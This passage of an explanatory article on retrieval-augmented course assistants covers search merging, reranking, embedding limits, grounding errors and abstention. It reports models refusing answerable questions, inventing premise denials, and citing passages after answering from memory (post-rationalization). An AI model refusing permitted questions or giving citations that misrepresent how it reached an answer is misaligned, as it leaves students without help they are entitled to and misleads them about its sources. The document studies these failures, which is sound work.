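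Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often merging does this kind of damage, on seven test collections with a small embedding model. The best method was a weighted average of the keyword and embedding scores, with 70% of the weight on embedding search. On average it beat embedding search alone in every collection, but it ranked the relevant documents worse for 8% to 21% of the questions and better for 12% to 72%. Reciprocal rank fusion was worse than embedding search alone on five of the seven collections, and did better only where keyword and embedding search were about equally good. According to their survey of software documentation, LlamaIndex's standard hybrid example still uses it.

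This damage mostly affected the order of the results. The weighted average pushed relevant documents out of the first ten for only 1% to 7% of questions, so a pipeline that passes ten chunks to the model would lose little. With a top-k of 2, however, the model never receives a relevant chunk that falls from second place to third.

Smaller studies also find gains from hybrid search. In *StratRAG* (2026), recall at 5 over 200 questions was 0.905 for hybrid search, 0.860 for embeddings and 0.815 for keywords. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) reports a ranking score of 89.0% for hybrid search and 80.7% for keyword search at a scientific facility, but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A course team could compare the methods on its own corpus by writing 50 typical questions and counting how often each method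 finds the right chunk.

### When the reranker drops the right chunk

Reranking brought the largest gain in the financial study. With it, the right document was among the first five results for 81.6% of questions, up from 69.5%, and in first place for 47%, up from 31%. It also took more time, since the reranker had to process 50 documents of about 920 tokens each, or about 46,000 tokens, for every question.

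A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. The merged search had the right document among its first ten for 80% of the questions, so a recipe like LlamaIndex's, which reranks ten chunks and keeps three, could not have exceeded 80% on those questions. Reranking 100 candidates instead of 50 raised the result from about 83% to 89%. Akarsu and colleagues report a drop to 46% with 20 candidates, which they attribute to right documents missing from the list. But in their own results, the first 20 included the right document for 88% of the questions, so the 46% probably reflects an error in that run.

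The reranker can also demote a chunk that the retriever had ranked correctly. Chauhan and Agarwal added a reranker and rechecked the questions that merging had harmed. On the three collections where reranking improved every search method, it fixed the results for 71% to 90% of these questions. But the share of harmed questions fell by only a third on one collection and not at all on the other two, because other questions were newly harmed.

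In the statistics course, a student who asks how to compute the sample variance needs the teacher's remark, in a lecture transcript, that this course divides by *n*. A reranker may well drop the rambling transcript and keep a tidy textbook section headed "Sample variance". One way to guard against this is to let the original ranking keep some influence. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry, reranks 100 candidates but gives the earlier retrieval score 15% of the final weight, a share tuned on training questions.

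### When two places are not enough

A plain top-k search can fill its results with near-duplicate chunks and leave out other relevant ones. Suppose a student asks whether illness excuses late homework, and the search returns two chunks. The late-work chunks in the 2025 and 2026 syllabuses are nearly identical, so they get nearly the same score and take both places. A note on medical exemptions ranks third and never reaches the generator. Good teaching makes this more likely because it repeats the same point in slides, lectures and assigned textbook pages.

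Course staff can delete duplicates before indexing. Another fix is maximal marginal relevance, which lowers a candidate's score if it resembles a chunk that the search has already selected. In a course with local conventions, this can exclude a passage the student needs. For example, the textbook's and the teacher's definitions of the variance are very similar texts, but the student needs both.

Some questions need more passages than the top-k allows, even without duplicates. Suppose six weeks of the course cover regression, one chunk summarises each week, and a student asks for an overview of everything the course taught about regression. Six chunks are relevant. With a top-k of 2, the best possible result is

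recall = 2 / 6 = 1/3

No embedding model or reranker can improve on this, since the limit comes from the setting. The generator may still write a fluent, fully grounded overview of two weeks. Assuming one summary per week is also generous, because if the course has two lectures a week, the transcripts of those six weeks alone fill about 100 chunks.

Raising the top-k to 6 makes full recall possible but doesn't guarantee it, because three chunks from the same week might all score well. A metadata filter is more reliable. Before ranking, it restricts the search to chunks whose labels meet a condition, such as "week = 7", so the pipeline can run one search for each of the six weeks and take the best chunk from each. (An agent, a model that decides when to search again, can do much the same.) The filter depends on correct labels, and a chunk labelled with the wrong week won't appear in the search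 for its actual week.

### Which combinations can an embedding return?

When a question needs several passages, a question embedding that would return them all together may not exist. For example, if embeddings have two numbers and length 1, all the chunks lie on a circle, and the two closest to any question are always neighbours. Six chunks can form 15 pairs, but the search can return only the six pairs of neighbours.

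More numbers make more combinations possible, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, put a bound on how many are needed. Suppose a search over *n* documents must be able to return every possible set of *k*, and the right documents must beat all the others by a score gap of at least 2γ. Each embedding then needs at least

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

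numbers, where C(n, k) is the count of possible sets. The proof is a packing argument. Every set needs its own question embedding, the required gap keeps these embeddings a minimum distance apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many.

The statistics corpus has 500 chunks, which form 124,750 possible pairs. With a top-k of 2 and the γ of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues use, the bound is only 5 numbers per embedding. For sets of ten chunks it is 20. Practical requirements are higher. When the researchers adjusted embeddings directly, without a language model, they needed about 42 numbers to make every pair among 500 documents retrievable, still far fewer than the 1,024 to 4,096 that the embedding models they tested produce. The bound starts to matter at the scale of web search, where sets of 1,000 from a billion documents need at least 6,177 numbers.

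Weller and colleagues also built a test set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, so that the questions cover nearly every pair among them. A smaller version contains only these 46 documents. The table gives recall in percent.

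| Search method | First 2 of 46 documents | First 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (embedding) | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The scores are remarkably poor for such easy questions, but the dimension bound doesn't explain them. The researchers found that 12 dimensions are enough to make every pair of the 46 documents retrievable, and these models have thousands. A later paper, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that dimension isn't the cause, because it proved that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the widest possible score gap grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size.

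In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored document embeddings fixed and calculated, for each question, an embedding that would rank the right documents as high as possible. These embeddings could reach at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while actual embedding models rarely exceeded 50%, even after extra training. This suggests that the stored documents could be found and that the models embedded the questions badly. However, the calculation used the right answers and could adjust hundreds or thousands of numbers in each embedding, so its recall is a generous upper limit and doesn't show that a model could learn to embed new questions equally well.

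*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, attributing 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few embedding dimensions, but it tested embeddings with at most 384 dimensions. A course team can ignore the bound itself. LIMIT is still relevant because its documents resemble a syllabus, with many unrelated facts in one text and a question about one of them.

Keyword search also misses passages when they use different words from the query. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's recall fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding. Storing one vector per token, as GTE-ModernColBERT does, keeps individual facts separate. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections a single embedding would have to be exponentially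 larger to rank as well. With one vector per token, the statistics corpus would need about 500,000 vectors instead of 500, which is still a small amount of data for an ordinary server. A strong model can also read a small collection in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents at once.

### CourseChat and follow-up questions

Students also ask questions that make no sense on their own. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. CourseChat runs on the university's own machines and serves six course offerings, each with its own document collection so that a question in one course can't retrieve material from another. The pipeline combines hybrid search, filters for the module or chapter, and a reranker.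 It prioritizes original lectures and readings over generated study cards, and discards passages that score below the course's minimum for relevance. The generator is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

After an explanation of net present value, a student might ask, "Can you show me that with numbers?" A search for this sentence could return any page with a worked calculation, because the sentence doesn't name the topic. The developers added a step that works out the topic from the recent conversation and searches for that, while the generator still receives the student's own words. Earlier answers help identify the topic, but they don't count as sources.

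Shapiro and Lindemann tested this step on six courses, using 20 scripted conversations with a total of 60 follow-up questions for each course. Follow-ups kept their intended topic in 23% to 52% of cases before the change, depending on the course, and in 90% to 100% after it. The total across all courses rose from 127 to 346 of 360, with the same generator. In one course, the median response time rose from 4.9 to 5.8 seconds.

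The gain is so large that it is hard to doubt, but the comparison is uneven because only one course had a full "before" run. For the other five, the developers compared the old topic-finding step alone with the complete new system. They had also developed the system against these fixed conversations, so real students would probably expose more failures. A search on the right topic may still miss the right passage.

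Rewriting a question helps much less when it is already complete. In the financial study, searching with four wordings of each question raised embedding search from 58.7% to 64.0%. Akarsu and colleagues call this benefit negligible because they compare the method with keyword search, although it is built on embedding search. Having a model invent an answer and searching for similar text lowered the embedding search result to 54.4%, probably because the invented figures were wrong. Searching with invented answers looks especially risky for the statistics course, since an invented answer about the sample variance would almost certainly divide by *n* − 1 and lead the search to the textbook instead of the teacher's material.

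In automatic correction, a model judges the first results and rewrites the question if they look poor. The correction triggered on 63% of questions. Merged search scored 65.8% with it and 69.5% without it.

### Turns that found no passage

Shapiro and Lindemann also looked at the 93 turns, out of 400 in five courses, in which CourseChat found no acceptable passage. Twelve of these were intended, because the instructor had restricted the conversation to a module and the student asked about something outside it. Another fifteen were follow-ups to quiz questions, and the wording of these follow-ups did not match any passage well enough. The remaining 66 concerned 24 topics.

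The developers then searched for these topics again using a short, clean statement of each concept, and found evidence for 19 of the 24. The material for those 19 had been in the corpus, but the search had missed it because of how students phrased their questions. The other five needed a check of the documents or the index. Adding searches built only from words in the student's question found evidence for 11 of the 24 original questions without changing the minimum score. Lowering that minimum might have found evidence for more, but it would also have let weaker passages through to the generator.

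## Why does the model misstate passages it was given?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on both the context and what the model learned in training. A basic pipeline doesn't check the finished sentences against the retrieved passages. The answer can therefore be wrong even when the model received the right passage.

Fixing the earlier stages does not remove these errors. Leung and colleagues had a language model sort 832 wrong answers from their pipeline by cause. It attributed 272 to the generator, including 178 misreadings of the retrieved text and 34 fabrications. After they changed the splitter and passed more chunks on, the total fell to 534, but the number attributed to the generator rose slightly to 288. These counts are rough, because the sorting model and the human annotators agreed on the type of error in only 40% of cases.

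*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that failed an exact-match test on 2,758 of 6,000 questions. For 1,510 of those, its input contained every paragraph needed to answer. Some of these answers were probably correct but worded differently from the reference answer, which exact matching counts as an error.

### What the model leaves out

An answer is usually shorter than the passages it draws on, so the model has to leave something out, and it can easily drop a condition. Suppose the 2026 syllabus cancels the late penalty for students who submit a doctor's note within seven days of the deadline. The assistant tells a student that a doctor's note cancels the penalty, and the student submits one two weeks after the deadline and is penalized. The answer is ungrounded because the syllabus supports the claim only with the seven-day limit. A quick check could easily miss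 the error, since nearly every word of the answer is in the syllabus.

Institutional rules contain many such conditions. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn policy documents into rules for software. The models repeatedly softened or dropped qualifiers, applied rules to the wrong group because the limiting text was elsewhere, and blurred the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". A model makes the same mistake if it tells a student that an absence will be excused when the syllabus only allows staff to excuse it.

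Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how common this is in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines, supplied the retrieved sections, and told the models to attach an exact quote to every claim. Another language model compared each claim with its quote, and it agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81). The wording was stronger or broader than the quote in 49 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims (7%) and 23 of GPT-5.4's 536 (4%). For example, "should" might become "must", or a recommendation for patients with diabetes might become one for all patients. If a course assistant made such errors at the same rates, and independently across claims, between a fifth and a third of its five-claim answers would contain at least one. Clinical guidelines grade their recommendations finely, though, so a syllabus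 is probably easier to restate accurately.

The model can also answer only part of a question. For example, a student asks for the minimum mark required on the exam and the maximum mark possible on a resit. The syllabus table gives 40% and 60%, but the assistant replies only, "You need at least 40%." A grounding check will pass this reply because its only claim matches the table. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), all ten experts found some form of incomplete answer before the researchers suggested what to look for.

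Retrieval can make answers less complete. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) measured what share of the statements needed in a good answer appeared in GPT-4o's answers. When the model cited retrieved evidence for a statement, the share rose from 63.7% without retrieval to 66.8% with it. When the evidence was retrieved but not cited, the share fell from 63.2% to 58.8%, so the model sometimes omitted a point it would have made from memory.

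### Merged facts and wrong sums

In the syllabus table, the resit cap is 50% for the project and 60% for the exam. Even if the converter has preserved the table perfectly, the model may tell a student that the project cap is 60%, which is the exam's cap. Leung and colleagues give a similar example from court judgments. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, their assistant correctly reported four years for one. For the other, who had received five years, it mentioned only a right to appeal.

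Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied misstatements by agents that compare several items before recommending or acting on one. They counted claims about the chosen item that its record did not support. In telecom customer service tasks, 54.1% of runs with the open model Qwen3-32B contained such a claim, and in every case the value belonged to another item. With Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 0.6%, so the error rate appears to depend heavily on the model.

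In the shopping tasks, most of these errors came from the user's request. If a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, the agent may describe the one it chose as waterproof although the listing doesn't mention it. The same can happen in the statistics course. A student asks, "Which test for two measurements of the same people doesn't assume a normal distribution?" The search returns the textbook's section on the paired t-test, which states that the test does assume one, but the model recommends the test and adds that it makes no such assumption.

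Models often make these errors even when they choose the right item. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of shopping runs selected to be rich in such errors. Among the runs that ended with the right product, 30% to 56% still contained one, depending on the model. They also built a checker that compares suspicious claims with the chosen item's record and corrects or deletes them. It reduced the share of affected runs from 51.4% to 6.2%, but the answers then contained about 19% fewer claims. They measured this reduction mostly with the checker's own detection method, plus some manual spot checks, so the true improvement may be smaller.

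Numbers bring a further problem, because the model has to decide which ones to combine and how. A student with 80 for homework, 70 for the project and 60 for the exam asks for a final mark. The average of the three is 70, but the syllabus weights them at 30%, 25% and 45%, which gives

0.30 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.45 × 60 = 68.5

A model that answers 70 has used the wrong formula but done the arithmetic correctly. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, an assistant was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It named the right company, so a test that checked only the name would have passed it, but it added two figures that did not belong together and reported $50 million instead of $30 million.

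### When memory or another passage interferes

If a teacher says in a lecture that the course divides by *n* to compute sample variance, a model given the transcript may still divide by *n* − 1, because nearly all of its training data does. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark for factual accuracy, found that when the search returned the wrong passages, models that knew the right answer tended to rely on their memory instead. This helps with general facts, but a local convention looks just like an error in the retrieved text, so the same tendency can give the student a wrong homework answer.

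Leung and colleagues attributed only 4 of the 832 errors they studied to this cause, but their test documents described fictional companies and court cases, which a model has no memory of. The risk is probably highest for statistics itself, where the model's memory is strongest. A course is unlikely to have more than a dozen or so such conventions, so staff could list them in the instructions that accompany every question. The system would then not depend on the retriever to find them.

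Other retrieved passages can also interfere. The retriever returns k chunks even when fewer are useful, so the context usually includes some that are related to the question but don't answer it. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested this by adding an unhelpful document to each question. On questions that need facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% without the addition, 81.0% with a random document and 33.0% with one written to resemble the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b declined much less, scoring 77.0%, 74.0% and 72.4% under the same three conditions. A language model wrote the misleading documents for each question, so they are probably more harmful than the chunks a course search would return.

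Newer models do much better with real retrieved pages. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on charts and other visual material in long documents, compared answers from the right pages alone with answers from three retrieved pages. Even when those three included every page needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower than with the right pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points.

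A passage can also be true but about the wrong year or place, like the late-work rule in the 2025 syllabus. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave such passages to six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly without any passage. Models that received only the misleading passage switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they also received the right passage. So having both syllabuses in the context seems much safer than having only the old one. However, every passage in the test named its year or place, which a chunk from the middle of a syllabus often doesn't.

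Even the strongest models can overstate how well a passage fits the question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, received a set of papers and reported whether earlier work had answered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

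### CourseChat with the right passages

Shapiro and Lindemann report both retrieval and generation failures in CourseChat, their tutor for business students. They sent ten textbook requests to the live system and had an agent review the replies. Three replies were supported by their sources, two contradicted their source, and one was only partly grounded. In the other four cases, the search missed evidence that was in the corpus. Every citation led to a real passage. The developers had selected the requests to diagnose problems, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary use.

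They also compared two systems without the search step, giving both the same question, earlier conversation and source passages in each of twelve cases. One was the production system, which uses Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was a trial system built on a larger model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6. The trial system had to list exact quotations from its sources before answering. A program then checked that each quotation was in the source, and replaced the answer with a standard message if any was missing.

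Nine of the twelve answers passed the checks, but one of those was materially wrong. The source qualified its claim about a benefit of holding cash, and the answer presented that benefit as guaranteed. The program could verify the quotation but could not tell whether the answer preserved its meaning. It withheld the other three answers. Two lacked evidence, but the third responded to a follow-up question that the system could have answered.

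The trial system was substantially better than the production system in three cases, modestly better in two, equal in three, mixed in one and worse in three. It corrected accounting and pricing mistakes made by the smaller model. But the model, the prompt, the answer format and the checks all changed together, so it isn't clear from the comparison which change helped. The developers kept the production system but acknowledge its weaknesses. In one case, the production system attributed an equation to an exercise that did not contain it.

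### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations protect students from these errors only if the cited text supports the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues measured this support in three steps, and the table gives each result as a percentage of all the claims a model made.

| Model | Has an exact quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Supported by the quote or other text the model had read |
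|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most models copy text accurately but quote too little of it. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the sentence it quoted recommended the aspirin without giving a starting week. The missing detail was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read, as the last column shows. Claude's sentences were often longer than GPT-5.4's, which explains part of the gap between the two models. Telling models that quotes must support every point of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap.

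The last column is the better guide to whether an answer is grounded, but the middle column applies to a student who reads a quote beside a claim. With Claude Opus 5, that student would be unable to confirm the whole claim almost two-thirds of the time.

Citations of whole documents are harder to check and can be less accurate. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records by three open models answering biomedical research questions. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The other 15.9% pointed to the wrong work, though a second judge put this share at 10.6%. Such mix-ups are probably rarer in a course corpus because it is far smaller than the biomedical literature.

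An answer can also be correct while its citations are incomplete. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) measures the share of necessary passages that a model cited, counting only the questions it answered correctly. When one passage was enough, GPT-5.2 scored 100% and Llama 3.1 8B, the model in CourseChat, scored over 99%. On a set of questions that needed two to four passages, GPT-5.2 scored 87.0% and Llama 54.3%. For example, a student who asks what happens to homework handed in on Tuesday needs both the late-work rule and the calendar. If the assistant cites only the rule, the student can't check that the deadline was Monday.

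### Citations attached after the answer

A cited passage may fully support a claim even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it. In evaluation software, by contrast, "faithfulness" means grounding.

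Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, cites passages by matching words instead of using their content. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages with citations. The researchers then copied a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for those words, and asked again. If the model now cited the altered passage, it had probably matched words. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

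In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. The control casts doubt on the 55%, because the model usually cites a passage again, even without the planted words, if it already cites that passage for another sentence. Counting those citations inflates the result. Planting words in relevant but uncited passages led the model to cite them in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

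If a student follows the citation and finds the right rule, it doesn't matter whether the model used it. It does matter when the rule changes, because the assistant may keep giving the old figure from memory while citing the new syllabus. Course staff can check for this in advance by changing the penalty from 5% to 7% in a test copy of the corpus and asking the question again. If the assistant still answers 5% with the altered rule in its context, it didn't get the figure from that rule.

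## Why does the pipeline answer when the documents hold no answer?

Suppose a student in the statistics course asks, "Can I bring a calculator to the exam?", and no document in the corpus covers this. A top-k search returns the k highest-ranked chunks however low they score, so with k set to 2 the retriever still returns two chunks. These might be the part of the 2026 syllabus that gives the exam's date and weight, and a passage of transcript in which the teacher tells the class to take out their calculators for an exercise. Both are related to the question, and the generator can easily combine them into "Yes, you can bring a calculator", with a citation for each.

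When the documents hold no answer, the retrieved chunks reach the generator in the same place and format as the results of a successful search, under the same prompt, which introduces them as the material to answer from. The model's training probably adds to the problem, because a passage that comes before a question in ordinary text usually contains the answer.

The generator's input also doesn't show whether the corpus lacks the answer or the retriever missed it. Declining is right in both cases, but a reply such as "The course has no rule on calculators" is false if the retriever missed the rule. "I couldn't find a rule on calculators in the course documents" is true either way.

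### A network administration course in Madrid

A Spanish study, *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026), tested this with an assistant used in a vocational programme in network and systems administration. According to its June 2026 preprint, the corpus held the materials the instructor had selected for one module, on network services and the internet. The program cut them into chunks of about 1,200 characters with an overlap of about 150, and passed the five nearest chunks to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The program set no minimum similarity, so abstention depended entirely on the model following its prompt, which told it to use only these chunks and to reply with a fixed message if they didn't contain enough information.

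After a classroom session with 19 students, a separate test of the same assistant used 30 prepared queries. The corpus contained full answers to 16 of them, and the assistant got 13 of these fully right and three partly right. Eight queries were deliberately about things outside the corpus, and the assistant declined seven. The other six belonged to neither group. The first author rated the answers, and an outside rater might have been stricter. Eight questions are too few to estimate a failure rate.

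The one failure came from a query about an OpenShift Route. OpenShift is Red Hat's platform for running software in containers, and a Route gives a program on it a public web address. Red Hat builds OpenShift on Kubernetes, an open-source container system, and the retriever returned passages about Kubernetes, which the model used to write its answer. The two systems share much of their vocabulary, so the passages probably looked like a good match. Parts of the answer may have been right, but the passages did not support it.

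A student in the classroom session also noticed that the assistant declined questions clearly unrelated to the course but occasionally answered questions on neighbouring topics that the materials did not cover. These are also the errors students are least likely to catch. All 19 students agreed that the answers seemed correct most of the time, but this measures their impression, not accuracy.

Students also met the opposite problem, with ten of the 19 agreeing that the assistant sometimes couldn't answer because it was limited to the syllabus. One pointed out that an unexpected technical error the notes didn't cover could leave a student stuck. In *Cuando la IA solo puede estudiar tus apuntes*, a blog post on the study, Borrás-Gené (2026) suggests using official course materials first, then extra resources that staff have checked, then external sources where necessary, with a label showing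 where each answer came from.

The instructor reported that an ambiguous question had produced no useful answer, and suggested that the assistant ask for details first. This seems right, because the documents may well answer what the student meant, and a refusal would keep the student from finding that out.

### Relevant text and sufficient text

The Kubernetes passages were relevant but did not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), from the same project, gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that explains broken links and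 mistyped addresses is highly relevant but insufficient.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The late-work rule from the 2025 syllabus is sufficient for a question about late homework because "10%" is a plausible answer given that text, even though it is wrong in 2026. A grounded answer therefore requires sufficient context but may still be inaccurate. If the pipeline retrieves the rules from both syllabuses and neither chunk names its year, the context is insufficient because it supports two answers and gives no way to choose between them. The model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not assume a missing link. For example, a passage that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born.

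Joren and colleagues tested automatic methods for labeling contexts as sufficient or insufficient against human judgments of 115 question-context pairs. They chose difficult pairs, and the insufficient contexts often contained a name from the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. Checking whether the context contained the reference answer agreed in 81%, but a live assistant has no reference answer to look for.

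The table shows how three models of 2024 responded to these 115 questions, in percent. The remaining answers were correct.

| Model | Sufficient context: declined | Sufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: declined | Insufficient context: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 14.3 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 12.7 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1 | 3.2 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

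With insufficient context, the models declined to answer far more often, but still only 50% to 62% of the time. Wrong answers nearly tripled for Gemini and rose more than tenfold for Claude. They barely rose for GPT-4o, partly because it still answered 23.1% of these questions correctly. Each half of the table covers only 50 or 60 questions.

On larger benchmarks, the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. The model may remember the fact, supply a missing link from memory, or guess right on a yes-or-no question. If the question is about one teacher's exam rules, a correct answer without sufficient context is mostly luck.

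Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often with retrieval. On questions about facts that change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them without retrieval and 18.6% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that any context makes models overconfident. But the retrieved pages were sufficient for 77% of these questions, so most of the drop is desirable. Wrong answers given with insufficient context are stronger evidence of overconfidence. Rashtchian and Juan report that the open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context, although the second figure covers only questions for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder.

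### Do newer models decline more reliably?

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft, a video game whose makers regularly add new items. The corpus held the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. It answered 700 of the questions, while another 300 asked about features that the wiki documented only later. One of these asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and would provide 0 points.

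Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial and count it as a failure because an old document can't show that something doesn't exist today. A course assistant would make the same mistake if a teacher announced a revision session after staff last updated the corpus and the assistant told a student that there was no session.

In 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with its thinking mode on or off), models declined more of the unanswerable questions after a single search for five chunks than with no retrieval. The earlier finding looks like the reverse because Joren and colleagues counted refusals across all questions, including the many that the retrieved pages answered. Passages that nearly answer a question may even help models decline, since a list of four armors makes it easy to see that a fifth is missing.

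More elaborate retrieval removed some of this benefit. When models could request up to two further searches, they declined fewer unanswerable questions in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Passing on ten chunks instead of five also lowered the rate of correct refusals, and so did adding query rewriting and reranking, for all 12 models tested. Builders add these techniques to find passages that a basic search misses, but when no passage contains the answer, the techniques probably just return passages that look more like they do.

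The way a question is asked also affects whether a model declines to answer. Each Minecraft question began with a short story about what the player was doing, and when the researchers removed the story, all ten models they tested declined more often. The story gives the search familiar material to match. A course assistant may likewise decline less often when students explain their situation at length.

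Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct refusals, although larger models answered more accurately. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of training models to decline, likewise found that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. A course team therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will fix this problem.

### Setting a minimum similarity

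The simplest control is a threshold. The pipeline discards every chunk that scores below it and declines if none remains. Suppose the staff of the statistics course collect 100 student questions, of which the corpus answers 80. To keep things simple, suppose also that the generator answers whenever it receives a chunk. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Minimum similarity | Unsupported answers (of 20 unanswerable questions) | Needless refusals (of 80 answerable questions) |
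|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 45 |

If unsupported answers and needless refusals are equally bad, 0.30 and 0.40 are the best settings, with 17 errors each. If an unsupported answer does as much harm as five needless refusals, the weighted total is 5 × 9 + 8 = 53 at 0.40 and 5 × 3 + 22 = 37 at 0.50, so the stricter setting is better. The best setting also depends on the mix of questions. If only one question in 20 were unanswerable, it would drop back to 0.40 under the same weights, because the stricter setting would cause many more needless refusals for each unsupported answer it prevented.

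The two groups of questions are likely to have similar scores because similarity measures topic, and a threshold works badly when they do. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the chunk with the late-work rule scored 0.71 and a slide that only reminded students of the deadline scored 0.96. A minimum of 0.8 would have discarded the rule and kept the slide. The Kubernetes passages might well have cleared a threshold too. CourseChat, the business tutor, has such a minimum, and some of the searches it left without results were on topics the corpus covered.

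Some scores can't support a threshold. Reciprocal rank fusion, for example, scores a chunk only by its positions in the keyword and embedding rankings. A chunk that comes first in both gets 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it answers the question or is just the least irrelevant text in the corpus. A builder who merges rankings this way has to apply the threshold to the original similarity scores or to a reranker's scores. Embedding models also differ in the scores they typically give, so the builder has to reset the threshold when changing models.

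### Telling the model to decline

An instruction to decline takes one sentence in the prompt and works fairly well when the evidence is simply missing, but models then decline too often. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrongly answering and wrongly declining, using 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions on 245 Korean reports on regional policy. It compared a plain pipeline that had a strict instruction to refuse with versions of the paper's own system, in which several model calls plan, search, draft and check. Every system ran three times with a Qwen model as the generator, and the table gives the range over the three runs.

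| System | Refused, of 10 unanswerable | Refused, of 90 answerable |
|---|---|---|
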